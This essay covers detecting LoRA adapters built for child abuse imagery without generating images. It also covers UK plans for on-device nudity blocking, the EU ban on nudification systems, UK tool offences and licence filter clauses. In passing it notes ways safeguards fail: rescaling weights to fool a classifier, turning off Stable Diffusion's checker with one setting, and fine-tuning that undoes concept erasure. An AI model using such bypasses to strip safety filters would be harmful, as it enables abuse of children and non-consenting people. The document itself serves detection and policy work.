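Developers usually test a safeguard by asking the model for the forbidden content and checking what it produces. They can't do this for child sexual abuse material, because generating it is illegal in the United States and many other countries, whatever the purpose. Researchers at MIT and Thorn, a child safety organisation, developed a way to test safeguards without generating the material. *Evaluation without Generation* (Suriyakumar, Sekhari and colleagues, 2026) presented the method in April, and a WebWire press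 release, *New method aims to keep kids safe from illegal AI-generated content*, announced it on 13 July 2026.

The method examines LoRA adapters, small add-on files that contain the changes from fine-tuning. People share adapters much more easily than whole models, and anyone with the base model can apply them. The researchers wanted websites to be able to check adapters when people upload them.

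Their technique, Gaussian probing, loads the adapter into its base model and feeds in random noise without a prompt. As the model processes the noise, the program records the activity in some of its internal layers. It never runs the decoder, so no picture appears. If H(Δ, νⱼ) is the average activity that noise sample νⱼ produces with adapter Δ, the adapter's fingerprint is

Φ(Δ) = (1/m) Σ H(Δ, νⱼ)

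where m is the number of samples. A simple classifier then learns from labelled adapters which fingerprints indicate a harmful specialisation.

The researchers tested the method on 126 adapters held by authorised organisations and known to be specialised for abuse imagery, without handling the underlying images. It identified all 126. Seventy-four were for FLUX.1, so offenders have not limited themselves to the oldest Stable Diffusion models. The method also flagged up to about 4% of other adapters, depending on the base model. Some of these apparent false positives may be correct, because some of the flagged adapters for adult content may have been trained on illegal images.

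The press release describes the method as "100 percent accurate" in identifying harmful adapters. The method did identify every harmful adapter tested, but the press release omits the false alarms. Suriyakumar and colleagues do not claim near-perfect detection in real use. The samples were small, with only 18 harmful adapters for Stable Diffusion 1.5. A method that missed 15% of such adapters would still have about a one in twenty chance of catching all 18.

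False alarms would be a practical problem for a large website. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, a site that received 100,000 harmless adapters would flag 1,000 of them. Its staff couldn't check those adapters by generating pictures, so they would have to rely on other evidence, such as the uploader's history or the file's description.

Adapter descriptions are often little help. Africa, Heine and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights*, examined 63,288 adapters on a large hosting site and found detailed training records in only 21%. Uploaders can also write whatever they like. The team, from the UK AI Security Institute, developed a test that takes less computation and reads the adapter's weights without running the model. An adapter adds a matrix to a layer's weights, and the test extracts the main direction in which that matrix pushes the layer's output.

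Using a direction avoids a weakness that Suriyakumar and colleagues had found in simpler tests of weights. On one website, adapters for adult content tended to make larger changes than others, so a classifier could use size as a shortcut. An uploader could then defeat the classifier by rescaling the weights. Rescaling does not change the direction, and Gaussian probing also withstood it.

Africa and colleagues tested their method only on harmless stand-ins. It distinguished adapters trained on the faces of children, teenagers and adults almost perfectly, scoring 0.993 on a scale where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The experiment shows that an adapter's subject can be identified from its weights. But an adapter trained on children's faces may have been made from a family's holiday photographs, so a test for abuse would also have to detect sexual content.

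Neither method can yet determine whether an ordinary base model can produce illegal images, or whether two adapters that look harmless would be harmful when combined. Both depend on someone running the test before an adapter spreads. A hosting site can test adapters when users upload them, but the adapters that offenders exchange on private forums never pass through such a site.

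## What laws and licences ask of filters on users' devices

Until recently, phone makers and model developers mostly decided for themselves whether to supply a filter. In 2026 the British government announced a law on nudity detectors in children's devices, and a European Union ban on AI systems that make intimate pictures without consent began to apply. Some developers' licences also require filters. Each rule hinders some of the people who might defeat a filter but has little effect on others.

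### Britain's demand to Apple and Google

In June 2026 the British government gave Apple and Google three months to detect and block nude images on children's devices. According to Stanciuc, the government threatened legislation and fines if they failed, and said it would explore criminal liability for technology bosses as a last resort. *UK plans to jail tech execs if kids keep seeing nudes* (Snow, 2026) named Apple's John Ternus as an example of an executive who might face prison.

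On 8 September the culture secretary, Lisa Nandy, told Parliament that the companies had made "significant commitments". She mentioned changes to their operating systems and the age checks Apple had introduced earlier in the year. She said these were a step in the right direction but did not match the scale of the crisis, so the government would legislate, though she gave no date.

The UK government's *UK to have world's strongest online child safety laws* (2026) lists the principles behind the law:

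- Nobody under 18 should be able to take, view or send a nude image anywhere on the device, including in the camera and in other companies' apps.
- The filters must be on by default, so that parents don't have to do anything.
- Only an adult who has passed a robust age check should be able to take, view or send such images.

The government may also place duties on the apps that children use. It has promised to reassess whether a law is needed if the companies build the protection themselves.

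AppleInsider's *UK repeats demands for child safety features that Apple already made* (2026) defends Apple's child safety tools as already robust and expanding with iOS 27. The title's claim holds for the second principle, since Communication Safety is already on by default, but a teenager can override it. Stanciuc cites a Bloomberg report that neither company blocks users from taking or sending nude images across the whole device.

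### The case for blocking at the camera

The government bases its argument largely on pictures that children take of themselves, often because someone has groomed or threatened them. It cites Internet Watch Foundation figures that 91% of child sexual abuse reports in 2024 included such pictures. Reports to the foundation's Report Remove service of sexual extortion, in which someone threatens to share a child's intimate pictures, rose from 19 in 2022 to 394 in 2025.

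Some of that increase may reflect more children learning about the service, but the figures still support acting early. A company that scans its servers finds a picture only after the child has sent it. If a filter stops the camera from taking the picture, the blackmailer has no picture to threaten the child with.

A warning is weak protection here because a frightened child will dismiss it. The plan's main advantage over what Apple and Google already offer is a block that the child can't override. Stanciuc reports that child safety groups support the plan.

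The block would not stop a blackmailer from using an ordinary photo of a child to make a fake nude on their own computer. It might stop the child from seeing the fake on their phone, but it would not stop the blackmailer from sending it to other people.

### What "impossible" would require

The people who might try to get past the block include curious teenagers, children under pressure and adults who coach them. Few of them would need to calculate an adversarial perturbation, because a child could use an older device or one that an adult has unlocked. The published attack on Google's detector altered finished picture files, so it would be little help to a child trying to take a photo with a phone that checks the camera's view.

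The age check may therefore matter more than the detector. Suppose a share a of children use a device that treats them as adults, and the detector misses a share m of nude pictures on the others. If all the children try equally often, the share of attempts that succeed is

a + (1 − a) × m

With a at 5% and m at 2%, that is 6.9%. Halving the detector's misses would reduce it only to about 6%. These invented numbers illustrate why the government can't get the result it wants from a better classifier alone. No classifier or age check is perfect, so "impossible" can only be an aim. A law would need a test that a company could pass, such as a maximum miss rate on an agreed set of pictures, and the announcement doesn't include one.

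The plan doesn't propose a limit on false alarms either. A company facing large fines for missed pictures would have good reason to set a low threshold for blocking, which would block many harmless pictures. A teenager can now dismiss a mistaken warning on either company's phones, but under the plan only a verified adult could override the block. The principles also make no exception for a 16-year-old who needs to send a doctor a photo of a rash.

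### The privacy objections

Stanciuc reports that privacy experts object to the plan because it means scanning on the device. To cover other companies' apps, the phone would have to check pictures before a messaging app encrypts them and after it decrypts them. This fits the definition of client-side scanning in *Bugs in our Pockets*, by Abelson and colleagues.

The plan is much less intrusive than Apple's abandoned 2021 scheme in one respect, since none of the principles requires a phone to report anyone. A phone could check a picture, block it and keep no record. Abelson and colleagues' warning about expansion is harder to answer, because companies whose detectors covered the camera and all apps could no longer tell a government that they have no such system.

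The filter would also stay on for adults who had not proved their age, including those who don't want to show identification or submit to a face scan. In practice, adults would have to supply the evidence themselves, although Prime Minister Andy Burnham described this as making companies prove that a user is an adult. How much privacy adults lose depends on who carries out the check and what information the checker keeps, and the principles cover neither.

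### The European ban on "nudification"

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, to prohibit supplying or using an AI system that generates realistic intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. It also prohibits systems that generate child sexual abuse material. The ban began to apply on 2 December 2026.

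Read literally, that would ban almost every capable image generator. The regulation therefore limits the ban on providers, the people or companies that put a system on the market, to two cases. One is a system intended for making such material. The other is a system that meets both of these conditions:

- producing the material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that doesn't require "significant technical modification"
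- the provider has not put in place reasonable and adequate safeguards to reliably prevent this and to correct misuse

*New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) separates these conditions from the one for deployers, who use a system under their own authority. A deployer breaks the ban only by using the system to make the prohibited material. A design studio that runs an unfiltered model to make landscapes does not break it.

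The regulation's recitals, which explain the law and help courts interpret it, list possible safeguards: cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering prompts and outputs, restricting use, detecting abuse and acting on complaints. The law firm Paul Weiss advises providers of image, video and audio models to revisit these measures.

What counts as "reasonable" depends on the system. Safeguards are "adequate" if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. The regulation sets no maximum bypass rate. To demonstrate adequacy, a provider would have to choose a test, but measured bypass rates for the same attack on the same filter can differ by more than half depending on the set-up.

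Some cases should be easy to decide. If an application has no filter and is built on one of the seven models that undressed a clothed person for AI Forensics, that result is foreseeable and reproducible without any modification. The 2022 Stable Diffusion checker would probably not be enough by itself in 2026 either, because newer safety methods also change what the model can produce.

A nudity filter is also a crude way to comply, because the law depends on who is pictured and whether they consented, which the filter can't determine. The ban doesn't cover nude pictures of invented people, cartoons, or realistic pictures in which intimate parts stay covered. A developer who blocks all nudity will block much that is legal. A developer who offers an app for making intimate pictures of real people must have a reliable way to collect and show those people's consent.

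### When somebody has removed the filter

The ban covers open models, because the AI Act's exemption for many free and open-source systems leaves out those that fall under its prohibited practices. The recitals mention open-source releases only when discussing what a provider should do after somebody bypasses the safeguards. The corrective measures must be reasonable given how the provider released the system. A developer can't recall copies already downloaded, but could fix the next version or remove an official option to turn the filter off.

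It is harder to say whether a developer is responsible for what people do after removing the filter. According to the recitals, safeguards must account for foreseeable circumvention "without significant technical modification". The regulation doesn't define "significant", but the word would be hard to apply to changing one setting, which was enough to load Stable Diffusion 1.4 without its checker. A developer whose only safeguard is a checker that anyone can switch off would therefore be in a weak legal position if the model readily undresses people in images without it.

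It is less clear whether fine-tuning counts as significant. A developer could reasonably say it does, because it changes the model's weights. But one step of fine-tuning undid one form of concept erasure, and someone who downloads a ready-made adapter doesn't have to do any training. If courts judge significance by how much effort an ordinary user needs, safeguards that withstand a prompt but fail against a popular adapter may not be adequate.

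The table shows how the ban probably applies to people who supply or use a general image model:

| What somebody does | Likely position under the ban |
|---|---|
| Releases it with adequate safeguards | Allowed, with a duty to correct misuse where reasonable |
| Releases it without them, and it undresses people on request | Banned |
| Releases a version made for undressing people without consent | Banned, even if some safeguards remain |
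| Removes the filter at work to make lawful pictures | Allowed |
| Removes the filter at work to make intimate pictures without consent | Banned |
| Does the same at home for private purposes | Probably outside the ban, but may be a crime |

The last row follows from the AI Act's definition of a deployer, which excludes people who use a system for personal, non-professional activity. The new regulation didn't change that definition. A teenager who uses a local model to make a fake nude of a classmate is therefore mainly subject to criminal law. AlgorithmWatch (2026), a group that campaigns on automated decisions, noted in April that national rules on digital sexual violence still varied widely across the EU. It supported adding a ban to the AI Act to hold providers and deployers accountable.

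Another uncertainty is whether a file of weights counts as an AI system. The AI Act treats a model as a component that becomes a system when somebody adds parts such as a user interface. A desktop program with a model inside it is plainly a system. A developer who publishes only the weights could argue that whoever builds the program is the provider.

In *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) recommended in October that the ban also cover the misuse of open-weight models, which suggests they did not think the text clearly covered it. The Commission has published draft guidelines on the ban and is taking comments until 8 January 2027.

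### Whom the authorities can reach

According to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*, national authorities and the EU's AI Office will enforce the ban. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover. Jarovsky explains that the higher figure is the limit for a large company and the lower figure is the limit for a small or medium-sized one. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could face a fine of up to €700 million, while a start-up with a turnover of €2 million could face at most €140,000.

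These penalties should influence a company with offices, customers and bank accounts in Europe, but they are less of a threat to an anonymous site run from abroad. Shultz and colleagues searched about 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and found 50 who were depicted in or associated with sexual deepfakes. Only eight had manipulated images online at the time. Most of the other findings were leftover search results or pages that used a member's name to advertise a tool. They concluded that most of the harm is on small and often offshore sites.

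Their remedy is to place duties on the companies these sites depend on, including app stores, payment providers, hosts and the registrars that sell web addresses. The Commission took a first step towards this on the day the ban began to apply, when it used a different law, the Digital Services Act, to ask Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta what they were doing to keep nudification apps off their services.

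Pressure of this kind can make abusive tools harder to find, but it does not affect a model and an adapter that someone has already saved on a laptop.

### Tools made for abuse imagery

The Crime and Policing Bill, which the British government introduced in February 2025, included an offence of making, adapting, possessing, supplying or offering to supply a tool for generating child sexual abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years. The bill defined a tool broadly enough that it could be a program or just a file.

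Because the offence includes possession, prosecutors would not have to show that the owner had published anything or run a business. It therefore covers offenders who work offline better than the EU ban does. The police still have to find the file, usually by seizing a device during an investigation.

The definition covers things "made or adapted" for creating such images. An adapter trained on abuse imagery clearly fits. A general image model without its nudity checker is more doubtful, because people remove the checker for many lawful reasons and the model remains a general tool. Prosecutors would presumably need other evidence of what the owner had adapted it for, such as further training or saved prompts.

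A strict offence also makes testing safeguards legally risky, since a test that defeats them could produce an illegal image. In November 2025 the British government proposed changing the bill so that ministers could authorise AI developers and child protection organisations to test models.

The EU's approach is narrower. Its ban doesn't apply where national law allows a "without right" defence, and the recitals list testing a system's compliance among the activities that defence can cover. The exception doesn't protect researchers in countries without such a defence, so methods that examine a model without generating pictures remain useful.

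### Filter clauses in licences

A model's licence sets the conditions under which its developer allows others to use it. Black Forest Labs' terms for FLUX.1 Kontext require a filter or manual review, whereas Stability AI's licence prohibits unlawful or exploitative uses.

A breach is usually easier to prove when the terms require a filter or human review than when they only forbid harmful use. An app developer who runs FLUX.1 Kontext with neither a filter nor a human reviewer breaks the terms even if every picture so far has been harmless, and anyone who can read the app's code can check whether it calls a filter. To prove a breach of a rule against harmful use, somebody generally has to find the harm.

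The FLUX condition also lets a business choose a filter that suits its customers. A museum whose pictures of statues keep triggering the supplied filter could replace it with a better one, or have an employee check each picture, and still comply.

A technical barrier affects everyone who runs the program, including anonymous users. A licence doesn't change the program, so it works only if the developer learns of a breach, identifies the person responsible and can make them stop, by threatening to sue or by asking a host to remove their copy.

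A business with a public app is easy to identify and has a lot to lose. Its investors and large customers may ask about licences before signing a contract, so a licence clause can influence the business even without a lawsuit. A host is also easy to identify, and it can remove a file for everyone who hasn't yet downloaded it.

None of this applies to an anonymous person with a saved copy of the model. The developer will probably never learn that this person switched off the filter, and someone who is already risking prison by making abuse images is unlikely to worry about breaching a contract.

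Even identifiable developers may ignore a licence clause that requires a filter if nobody checks. Very few of the Hugging Face applications that AI Forensics examined had a filter, though the licences of many of the underlying models may not require one.

The EU ban gives application developers a stronger reason to include a filter. A company that builds the model into its own app may be that app's provider under the regulation. If it leaves out the filter, it would then risk a fine as well as a complaint from the model's developer. The regulation lists "usage restrictions" among possible safeguards, so a model developer can cite a licence clause as part of its defence, although a clause alone would be unlikely to "reliably prevent" misuse.
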